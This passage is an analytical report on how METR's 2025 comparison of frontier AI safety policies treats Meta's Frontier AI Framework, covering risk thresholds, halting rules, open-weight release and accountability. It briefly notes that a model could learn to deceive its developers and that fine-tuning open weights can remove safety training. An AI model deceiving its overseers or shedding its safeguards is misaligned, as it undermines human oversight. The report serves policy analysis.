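# How METR's 2025 "Common Elements" report treats Meta's Frontier AI Framework

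## What did Meta publish, and how did METR compare it with other policies?

A frontier AI safety policy is a company's published protocol for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and mitigating those risks. Frontier models match or exceed the best in existence. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first such policy in September 2023. Meta published its own, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025. Twelve companies had such a policy by March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared.

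METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation, according to METR's *Updates*. It evaluates models before release, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and reviews companies' own risk reports. METR also has a stake in the kind of document it compares here, because it advocates frontier AI safety policies in general, though not any one company's. It introduced the idea in 2023, explained that September why it found such policies promising, and offers support to companies that want to write one.

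### The Seoul commitments

Companies published most of the twelve policies to fulfil a promise. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu of China. Each agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

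The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. Companies promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they would choose and apply mitigations, and to set out in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold. In the most demanding clause, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The UK government put this pledge near the top of its press release. The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in this work, internal roles and resources, public transparency, and an explanation of how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part.

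The text lets companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors". They may define these by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. The text requires that someone be able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can change its approach later if it explains why in public.

The UK government added more companies to the list on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still showed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published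 a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve are the companies in METR's comparison. Meta published its framework about a week before the deadline.

### Meta's framework and its versions

Meta announced the framework in a post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, and tied it to the Seoul promise. The company said the framework aimed to maximise the benefits of its most advanced systems, including innovation and competition, and to guard against the most serious risks. Meta (2025) describes the framework itself more narrowly, as a set of processes for keeping the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" within tolerable levels and as one part of a wider governance programme that also deals with other risks.

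Meta's framework defines a catastrophic outcome as a large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm that could plausibly result directly from access to frontier AI. It names six such outcomes in two risk domains. The three in cybersecurity are an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The three in the chemical and biological domain are the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people, and the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.

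Meta used four tests to choose these six outcomes. It must be possible to trace a causal pathway to the outcome and simulate part of it; the harm must be catastrophic; the outcome must not already be achievable, in the form described, with existing tools; and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk that fails any of these tests falls outside the framework, even if Meta considers it serious for other reasons.

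Meta sets three risk levels for models within the framework's scope, each with a default action: moderate (release), high (do not release) and critical (stop development). However, it defines that scope in two ways. The introduction applies the framework to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is also the Seoul wording, while the appendix of definitions limits frontier AI to models that "exceed" those capabilities. A new Meta model that only matched its best rivals would therefore be covered under the introduction's wording but not the appendix's.

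The copy of Meta's framework in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, is labelled "Version 1.1", but AGORA dates it to 3 February 2025, the day the framework was first published. Meta also still writes in it, "This is the first iteration of our Frontier AI Framework." AGORA's copy, which leaves out the preliminary material and most footnotes, has no changelog. METR's index shows no sign of a substantial revision either. In December 2025 it listed last-updated dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but only a publication date for Meta. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* reproduces the index as of 20 March 2026, with four superseded versions of Anthropic's policy and a single, unnumbered entry for Meta.

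Meta describes its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, labeled "Version 2", as the "second iteration" of the document once titled the Frontier AI Framework, so version 1.1 belongs to the first iteration. The second iteration adds loss of control as a third risk domain. None of these documents lists what Meta changed between the first text and version 1.1. This gap probably matters little for METR's comparison, because the passages METR quoted in March 2025 on thresholds, risk assessment, release decisions and future updates match version 1.1 word for word.

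### From three policies to twelve

METR first published its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in August 2024, when only three Seoul signatories had released detailed policies. It described what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common and quoted the relevant passages. The November 2024 revision still covered those three and mentioned a fourth policy, from the AI coding company Magic, only in a footnote. The list then had eight shared components, including one on halting both development and deployment.

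The March 2025 edition added nine companies, including Meta, and METR checked whether their policies contained the common elements it had already identified in the first three companies' policies. METR also split the element on halting in two, bringing the total to nine elements. Because the elements came from those first three policies, something that Meta includes and the three do not share has no obvious place in the table. For example, Meta's framework has a section on assessing a model's benefits, and no common element corresponds to it.

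The table below lists the nine elements as METR defines them and the number of policies in which METR found each one in March 2025.

| Common element | What METR looks for | Policies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new mitigations | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | 11 |
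| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, and safeguards in the model, against misuse of dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if dangerous capabilities arrive before the mitigations do | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | The same commitment, applied to building the model | 7 |
| Capability elicitation | An intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
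| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Concrete timelines for testing, such as before deployment, during training and afterwards | 9 |
| Accountability | An intention to set up internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its policy | 10 |
| Updating over time | An intention to revise the policy periodically, with a protocol for doing so | 12 |

The December 2025 edition kept the same twelve companies and nine elements. METR replaced excerpts from companies that had rewritten their policies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. For Meta, it quoted the same passage on updates as in March. The main addition is a set of extracts from two regulatory texts, the European Union's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53. The Code is a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign in connection with the EU's AI Act. Senate Bill 53 requires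 large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. METR's list of posts, which runs to early November 2026, includes no later edition.

### How to read METR's tables

One table in METR's report lists the policies that contain each common element. Another lists the threat models each policy covers, meaning the routes by which an AI system might cause catastrophic harm. Meta's entry is cybersecurity together with chemical and biological risks. Most of the report consists of excerpts from the policies, grouped by element and usually with page numbers, after short introductions written by METR.

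METR's first table records only whether each company's policy contains an element, and it doesn't score or rank the companies. The entries on halting require commitments, while those on elicitation, accountability and updating require only intentions. Policies listed under the same element can also differ widely, most clearly in the last row, on updating, which includes all twelve companies. In the March 2025 edition, METR quotes Amazon's commitment to revisit its framework at least once a year and Microsoft's plan for an explicit discussion every six months. Naver says in one sentence that it will keep its framework up to date. Meta writes that it expects to update its framework "in the future" and names no interval.

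METR's excerpts are therefore more useful than its tally, which is in turn more useful than its summary. The March 2025 edition concludes that, where mitigations fall short, "the frameworks commit to halting development and/or deployment of the model". METR's own table does not support this for every company, since Cohere, xAI and Nvidia appear in neither of the two rows on halting. The December 2025 edition repeats the conclusion unchanged.

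The regulatory extracts also need careful reading. Under updating, for instance, METR quotes the Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market and to add a changelog to every update. It also quotes SB 53, which requires developers to review their frameworks annually and to publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. METR does not criticize Meta's open-ended expectation for being less specific than these rules, and in the December 2025 edition it calls its report "descriptive, not prescriptive". It adds that a gap between a policy and a regulation need not mean that a company is failing to comply, because METR may have overlooked a passage, the rule may not apply to the company or may not yet be in force, or the company may keep its compliance documents elsewhere. METR also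 notes in a separate footnote that some companies may cover accountability in other policies.

METR's tables record what companies wrote, not what they did. METR mentions as background that Meta, like Anthropic and the research organisation RAND, has assessed the biological risks of AI models, but that work doesn't affect whether Meta is listed in a row. A company could be listed in all nine rows and then ignore its policy, or be missing from several despite having careful procedures that it hasn't published.

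METR states on its index page that listing the policies "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance", and that it hopes to make them easier to compare and critique. It also refers readers to some critiques, including a Federation of American Scientists article on the shortcomings of current frameworks, such as underspecified risk thresholds.

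## When does Meta's framework require a halt to release or development?

Meta's framework requires Meta to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment. It bars release earlier, when a model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario without enabling one. METR quotes both rules and lists Meta in both of its rows on halting.

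### From outcome to risk level

Each of the six catastrophic outcomes has one or two more specific threat scenarios, eight in all. In the scenario on software flaws, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, on average, and does so quickly or for much less than black-market services charge. In one of the biological scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skill can reliably carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta gives examples of the "enabling capabilities" each scenario needs, such as solving hard hacking exercises at a professional level. It withholds the full list and the steps that make up each scenario because it is still working out how to balance transparency and security.

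Meta tests in two rounds. It first checks an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities. If the model falls short on any of them, the scenario is out of reach for now and training continues. If the model is good enough at all of them, Meta tests whether it would enable the scenario itself. Neither round has a pass mark, because, as Meta writes in a footnote, current evaluations cannot support fixed numerical measures. Experts weigh the evidence instead, and for the same reason they also judge whether uplift is "significant".

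The results place the model at one of three levels.

| Risk level | Test | Default action | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" |
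| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any | Do not release; mitigate until the risk is moderate | A core research team, with protection against theft |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

Meta's framework defines the critical risk level in two ways, and METR's excerpts include both. In the table, a model is critical only if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and the risk can't be mitigated. Elsewhere, a model is critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario, and development stops if the risk can't be mitigated. Development stops under the same conditions either way, but the tightest access limits apply only to models classed as critical. Under the table's definition, a model that could uniquely enable a threat scenario wouldn't be subject to those limits as long as Meta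 believed it could mitigate the risk.

### The four-step procedure

Meta doesn't go straight from a worrying test result to a permanent stop. If a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and takes four steps:

1. It applies mitigations, to bring the risk down to moderate if possible.
2. It looks for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophic outcome.
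3. If it finds any, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model.
4. If it finds none, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

In the March 2025 edition, METR quotes the pause, the search for barriers and the reassessment under deployment mitigations. Its excerpts on halting contain only the rule that Meta will stop development, so a reader who goes straight to that section will miss the other steps.

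The third step gives Meta the most discretion. A model that passes through it "can move to the High threshold", so Meta can resume development but still cannot release the model. Meta reasons that a threat scenario covers one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and the rest may still be blocked. For instance, a group that has learned to produce a dangerous pathogen may have no means of spreading it. Ending development whenever a model could complete one part would also stop models that could not cause the catastrophe.

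That is a reasonable argument, and the continued ban on release limits the damage if Meta gets the answer wrong, but it does not remove the risk. In its introduction to the element on halting development, METR warns that training a dangerous model is hazardous when security is too weak to prevent theft of the weights, and that some problems, such as a model learning to deceive its developers, can only be addressed during training.

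Meta both looks for the barrier and rewrites the test. The framework has no standard for how solid a barrier must be and no limit on how many times Meta can repeat this process. Outside experts take part "where relevant". Adding a scenario does not by itself lower a model's risk level, because a model is critical if it uniquely enables any one scenario on the list, and the original scenario is still there. To lower the level, Meta must also conclude that the original scenario was not sufficient for the outcome, and the framework does not explain how Meta would reach that conclusion.

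Meta also reasons in reverse that if a model cannot enable the threat scenario, it cannot be used to bring about the outcome. This holds only if the listed scenarios cover every route to the outcome. For high-impact biological weapons, Meta lists two scenarios that appear to be alternatives: a group scales up production of a known agent, or it improves a weaker agent. The tests would miss a third route until someone thought of it. Meta accepts that it may have to add scenarios, and it runs periodic exercises to look for them.

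Meta's definition of development makes it unclear what a pause would stop. The definition covers training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release, but fine-tuning is also the first of Meta's example mitigations. Taken literally, a pause would rule out some mitigation work. Meta presumably means to pause work that makes the model more capable. OpenAI addressed this explicitly in its 2023 policy, which said that its limit on development should not prevent work to make a model safer.

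### What counts as "uniquely" enabling

METR's excerpts on halting include the phrase "uniquely enable" but not Meta's definition, which is in the framework's appendix. A model meets this definition if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Even a very dangerous model therefore doesn't meet it if the scenario would still occur with the model held back by Meta.

The case for this approach is that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, holding back a model prevents no attacks and denies everyone else the benefits. Meta says it wants to avoid "over-ascribing risk" based on a capability alone. Many of the capabilities it tests for, such as good knowledge of biochemistry, have far more harmless uses than harmful ones.

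The weakness is that "elsewhere" includes other companies' AI models. Meta describes an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has only existing resources, including existing AI models. If a rival has already released a model that can carry out a threat scenario, and Meta then builds one that is equally good at it, Meta's model is not critical, because the scenario could occur without it. It doesn't fit the definition of high either, because that level excludes models that enable a scenario. If it adds little to what the rival's model offers, it meets the test for moderate, and the default is release.

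Meta's framework covers an outcome only if existing tools do not already make it achievable. Meta says it may remove outcomes that no longer qualify, so one company's release could also take a whole outcome off Meta's list. If several companies adopted Meta's test, each release would make the next easier to justify, even as the number of dangerous models grew.

Other companies avoid this by using a fixed baseline, which a competitor's release doesn't change. In METR's excerpts on biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI's 2025 policy uses the tools available in 2021. METR interprets Google DeepMind's baseline as one without generative AI.

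### A worked example: automated scams

Meta's third cybersecurity outcome, widespread damage from fraud, has a single threat scenario, in which a model automates an entire scam for much less than the same services cost on the black market. Meta's example is "pig butchering", where a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust before persuading them to hand over money, often for a fake investment. The model would have to groom the victim, evade attempts to shut down the operation, coordinate across several platforms and move the money. The example capabilities are using websites and software tools, and planning and carrying out long tasks.

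A model that Meta is training might write convincing messages at the first checkpoint but lose track of its plan after a few steps. It would lack an enabling capability, so training would continue. If it finished training in that state and gave scammers no significant help, it would be at the moderate level and Meta could release it.

Suppose instead that a later version can keep up hundreds of conversations and remember what it told each victim, but people still have to set up the accounts and transfer the money. The model provides significant uplift because it does much of a scammer's work, but it can't complete the scam alone. It is therefore high risk, and Meta must keep it in-house until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate.

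Further training then produces a version that can run the whole scam at a tenth of the black-market price, which no other available model can do. Meta pauses development. It trains the model to refuse such requests and adds filters for misuse, but its testers keep getting past these safeguards. Meta then asks whether anything else would prevent *widespread* damage. Its experts might conclude that large-scale fraud needs thousands of bank accounts in real people's names, and that the model cannot obtain them. Meta would then write a new threat scenario about acquiring accounts in bulk, find that the model cannot carry it out, reclassify the model as high risk, and resume development. If the experts found no such barrier, Meta would keep development on hold until it had identified mitigations that worked.

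Reasonable experts could disagree about whether needing those bank accounts is a firm barrier or a minor obstacle, because criminals already recruit people to lend or sell theirs. Whether development resumes or stops would depend on that judgement.

If a rival's model on general sale could already run the scam just as cheaply, Meta's model would no longer be unique and might offer scammers little they couldn't already buy. Its risk level could then drop from critical to moderate without any change to the model or its safeguards.

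### How other companies' halting conditions compare

METR's excerpts on halting differ most in what triggers a halt and how firmly the company commits to one. Microsoft makes the plainest commitment, saying it "will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation practices can address that risk. Amazon makes a similar promise about deployment only, and METR does not list that promise under halting development.

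Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it in both 2025 editions, set out the most detailed consequences. If a model needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 and Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any comparable or more capable model until its security met the standard. Meta's risk levels include no similar promise to withdraw a model. They govern the decision to release. For released models, Meta says only that it "may choose" to re-evaluate some of them when the framework changes.

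OpenAI's 2023 policy was the closest to Meta's in structure, with one limit for deployment and a higher one for development. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation scored medium or below, and develop it further only if the score was high or below. Its 2025 policy replaced the scores with two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the Critical threshold, it halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard for that level. The Critical threshold requires a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". This is a little like Meta's uniqueness test, but it concerns the kind of threat, while Meta's test concerns whether one particular model is indispensable to the threat. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on deployment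 and can accept any remaining risk.

Google DeepMind made the weakest commitment of the five. In the policy METR quoted in March 2025, the company said its response to a risk it could not readily mitigate "may involve" pausing deployment or development. The version quoted in December instead gives examples of when the risk is acceptable enough to proceed. In both editions, METR lists Google DeepMind under halting deployment and under halting development.

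METR also added two companies to the halting rows in December. It listed xAI under deployment because xAI had set thresholds for release, including a rule that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It added Nvidia to the development row because Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Meta's text is far more specific than Nvidia's, but its trigger for stopping development is harder to meet than Microsoft's because it requires both an unmitigated risk and a model that uniquely enables a threat scenario.

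### What has changed since METR's comparison

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's 2025 excerpts therefore contain a stronger commitment than Anthropic now makes.

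Meta published the second iteration of its framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous". In the table of risk levels, "Stop development" has become "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations". The framework still restricts development and deployment, although the new labels sound weaker. Meta can deploy a high-risk or critical model only after implementing mitigations and validating that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It can continue developing a critical model only if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

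The new thresholds are easier to reach. A model is now high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and critical if continued development could do so. Uniquely enabling a scenario is still a second criterion for the critical level. Meta also assigns the level before it applies mitigations, which resolves the earlier ambiguity in most cases, although that second criterion still refers to a risk that Meta cannot mitigate. The measures for critical models no longer include the search for further barriers.

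Meta has also fixed much of the moving-baseline problem. An outcome now qualifies if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's release should no longer remove it from the list. The scam scenario now compares costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI, instead of with black-market prices. Its example capabilities now include creating and managing tens of thousands of social media and financial accounts, which is similar to the ability that was missing in the worked example above.

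Meta has since renamed the framework again. In October 2026, the company said in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* that it trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The announcement gives no risk levels or halting conditions, so readers cannot tell from it whether the April rules still apply.

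## How does the framework handle the release of model weights?

Meta's framework has no separate rule for open release, the publication of a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. An open release is judged by the same risk levels as any other. When Meta tests a model, it takes the release plan into account by assessing whether the risks would stay within its thresholds if the model were released as planned.

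### Meta's case for openness

In the framework, Meta argues for releasing model weights mainly on the grounds of transparency. People who have the weights can study how a model works, which Meta expects to improve understanding and trust. They can also test the model's capabilities themselves, and their findings can improve Meta's risk assessments. Meta says it intends "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem".

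In the announcement that came with the framework, Meta also argues that open models encourage competition by giving people free access to technology that is often expensive. It calls open sourcing "not optional" and essential to American leadership in innovation, economic growth and national security.

The safety part of this case has a timing problem, because most outside researchers can examine open weights only after Meta has published them. Meta can't take the weights back, so the findings can inform only later releases. Meta could get some of the same benefit earlier by first giving a model to a few trusted partners, which its framework allows. The framework also lists better monitoring of open models after release as a topic for further research, so Meta evidently thinks the current methods need work.

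The framework limits openness. The Center for AI Policy, which calls for binding safety evaluations, wrote in February 2025 that Meta had acknowledged certain models may be too dangerous to release. It called this a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open-source AI.

### Where the release plan enters the rules

Meta gives three examples of release. In a closed deployment, Meta uses the model internally or in its products. In a limited release, a few trusted outside partners get access. A full release makes the model available for open research and development. A public API, which lets anyone use a model on the company's servers without obtaining its weights, doesn't clearly fit any of these.

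At the high risk level, the rule is "do not release", so the weights have to stay private. The rule also seems to keep a high-risk model out of Meta's own apps, since closed deployment counts as a form of release. But elsewhere Meta promises only that it will not release such a model "externally", and it's unclear whether a chatbot in WhatsApp would count as external.

At the moderate level, where release is the default, security measures "depend on the release strategy", and mitigations depend on that strategy and on the test results. This is sensible, because there is little point in guarding weights that Meta is about to give away. But it means Meta sets no minimum safeguards for an open release, so safety depends on Meta having put the model at the right level.

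Meta considers the planned release from the start of its risk assessment, because the plan affects which tests it runs. The critical level also depends on the plan, because its definition refers to the proposed deployment.

### Why possession of the weights matters

In the December 2025 edition, METR gives a general warning that deployment mitigations, the safeguards on a model in use, work only as long as the developer securely holds the weights. METR cites a RAND report on preventing the theft of weights and a paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues on the safety risks of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Someone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to undo the developer's safety training.

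Meta's own examples of mitigations show the difference. The table applies METR's point to them; neither METR nor Meta makes this comparison.

| Meta's example | While Meta hosts the model | After Meta publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, for instance to refuse harmful requests | Users may trick the model but can't retrain it without Meta's permission | Users with enough skill and hardware can train the refusals away |
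| Misuse filtering and response protocols | Meta can block answers and suspend accounts | Users can run the model without the filter, out of Meta's sight |
| Sanctions screening and geogating (blocking by location) | Meta can check each user | Meta can check the people who download from it, but not those who get a copy from them |
| Staged release | Meta can stop or go back a stage | Meta can't go back |

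METR's warning may be a little too absolute. The report's notes also cite *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues on protections meant to survive modification by users. Meta's framework doesn't mention such methods, but if they became reliable, some safeguards would keep working after release.

METR doesn't apply the warning to Meta in the December edition. It quotes Meta's measures for each risk level under deployment mitigations, including the line about the release strategy, without comment. Its excerpts also leave out Meta's stated intention to keep releasing models openly, so a reader who relied on them could miss why the warning matters for Meta in particular. Two other companies acknowledge the problem in the passages METR quotes. Magic says the effectiveness of its mitigations generally depends on keeping its models securely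 in its possession, so it puts particular emphasis on security. G42 says its mitigation levels are based on the assumption that nobody has breached its security.

Meta's rules and METR's warning together imply, though neither states it, that the same capability could be acceptable behind an API and unacceptable as open weights. Suppose a model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen. Behind an API, the model refuses such requests, and a filter catches most attempts that get past the refusals. Testers find that novices do no better with the model than without it, so it is at the moderate level and Meta can release it. If Meta planned to publish the weights, the testers would have to assume that someone would remove the refusals and run the model without the filter. Novices would then get significant help, and the model would be high risk.

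On this reading, Meta's risk levels apply to a model together with its release plan. Meta's wording supports this, since Meta says it tests against the "target release approach". An open release therefore needs a stricter test, close to testing the model with no safeguards at all.

### Does Meta test what users could do with the weights?

METR describes two ways to use fine-tuning in capability elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Testers can train the model to stop refusing or to do better at the task being tested. These tests help anticipate what a thief could do with stolen weights, and METR calls them "especially relevant" if end users can fine-tune the model, as they can when its weights are open.

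In the passage METR quotes under this element, Meta says it prepares the test version of a model to account for the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use. Scaffolding is software built around a model, for example to let it run programs or work through a long task. Meta also accounts for capabilities, such as automated AI research, that could be used to improve a model further. The passage doesn't mention fine-tuning.

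OpenAI's 2025 policy is more specific. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they adjust their methods to the access attackers are likely to have, such as "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI also lists releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a change that can bring the model back under its assessment process. METR lists seven companies under elicitation, and its excerpts from four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 and Microsoft) mention fine-tuning as part of testing. The excerpts from Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon don't.

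The main text of version 1.1 never mentions fine-tuning as a way to find out what a model can do, so the omission isn't limited to the passage METR chose. The text does mention fine-tuning as a mitigation, as a part of developing a model, and in its definition of full release, which covers "pre-trained and/or fine-tuned versions". Meta also says that it assesses how a model's capabilities "might be enhanced", which could easily include fine-tuning, and its testers may well do it. But Meta hasn't committed in writing to fine-tuning models as part of its assessments, which is a serious gap for a company that plans to publish weights.

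Open release also makes it harder to correct for a test that was too optimistic. Meta tests against the tools in the "current ecosystem", and it may count an attacker's costs and limited computing power as barriers. After publication, the tools get better and computing gets cheaper while the weights remain available. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do. If Meta found that it had underestimated a hosted model, it could tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it cannot do either with weights that people have already downloaded.

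### Google DeepMind's benefits clause

Google DeepMind's 2025 policy explicitly addresses open release. For models that have reached a capability threshold for misuse or AI research, one of the company's examples of acceptable risk concerns security. The company can satisfy it by protecting the weights at the recommended level, by judging that other protection is adequate, or by judging that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

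This could allow Google DeepMind to publish a model that has crossed a threshold. A separate example requires deployment mitigations to have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, which would be hard to achieve with open weights. But the policy introduces both examples with "if, for example", so it's unclear whether the company has to meet both conditions. METR quotes the clause under its two elements on halting and doesn't discuss what it means for open release.

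Meta also weighs the benefits of any model below the critical level. For a high-risk model, those benefits can influence development but can't justify publishing the weights, because Meta bans external release of high-risk models with no exception for benefits. This makes Meta's written policy on open release stricter than Google DeepMind's, contrary to what Meta's reputation might suggest. In practice, much depends on how readily Meta's experts decide that a model gives "significant" uplift.

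### Protecting weights that stay private

Not publishing a model protects nobody if someone steals it. Meta promises to protect critical models against theft only as far as is "commercially practicable", a phrase it doesn't define. The phrase could let Meta skip only absurdly expensive measures, or any measure that would slow down the business. Oddly, the promise for high-risk models has no such qualifier, so the wording is looser for the more dangerous models, even though fewer people may have access to them.

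Google DeepMind uses numbered security levels that align with a RAND scale. Each level describes the attackers that the defences should stop. The table combines the definitions and recommendations that METR quotes.

| Level | Attacks it should mostly stop | Where Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Models that give uplift with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or that can manipulate people at scale |
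| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Models that substantially accelerate AI development |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Models that can fully automate AI research teams |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | None |

These levels are recommendations, so they aren't firm promises either. Google DeepMind can accept other security if it matches that of similar models. For level 4, it says the whole field must take on the task. Still, the numbers let an outside auditor ask whether the company's defences would stop a criminal syndicate. Meta names no attacker, so an auditor would first have to work out what Meta was promising.

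The regulatory texts that METR quotes also allow for open release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have safeguards robust enough against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking the release strategy into account. Meta's framework leaves out a similar test.

### From Llama to Muse

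Meta had been releasing the weights of its Llama models since February 2023, according to Fortune (2026), but it sounded more cautious within six months of publishing the framework. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it did not release the weights. Reports at the time said the company would release closed versions first, for safety and competitive reasons, and open some versions later. Meta says the framework's successor, which it published that month, covers its frontier deployments whether they are open, closed or behind a controlled API.

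Meta resumed open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta used the larger model to train it. Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card and is much smaller than rivals' leading models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). It may therefore fall outside the 2025 framework, which covers only models at or beyond the frontier.

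Zuckerberg explained the move in a long letter published the same day. He argued that a few companies or institutions should not control superintelligence, and he called a "balance of power" the foundation of safety, as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He also wanted American open models to compete better with Chinese ones and complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data.

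In its February 2025 framework, Meta argued that openness helps outsiders find a model's flaws. Zuckerberg's safety argument in his letter was instead that openness stops anyone from gaining too much power. This newer argument works better for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, because defenders against cyberattacks can use open models too. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it had used a Chinese open-weight model against a cyberattack because closed models restrict security work. But a group that makes a pathogen with a model's help can do terrible damage even if many other people have the same model. Critics told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Zuckerberg wasn't fully reckoning with the risks of rapid AI development.

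On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and agentic work. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that two Mac Studio desktop computers can run it, so limited computing power is a weaker barrier to misuse than the model's size might suggest.

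Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights and deploy them on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). It also said the model had passed release criteria based on its current framework. Meta thus recognises the problem that METR described, but its safeguard is in the weights, where users can try to remove it. Such releases may also receive less outside checking. In August the Trump administration told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited by The Straits Times.

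## Who is accountable at Meta, and what did METR find missing?

Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to release a frontier model to "a leadership team" but doesn't name its members. METR lists Meta under accountability in both the March and December 2025 editions of "Common Elements", since that element requires only an intention to set up oversight. In March, the only element METR did not find in Meta's framework was the timing and frequency of evaluations. By December, METR had listed Meta under that element too, apparently without any change in Meta's text.

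### Who reviews a model and who approves it

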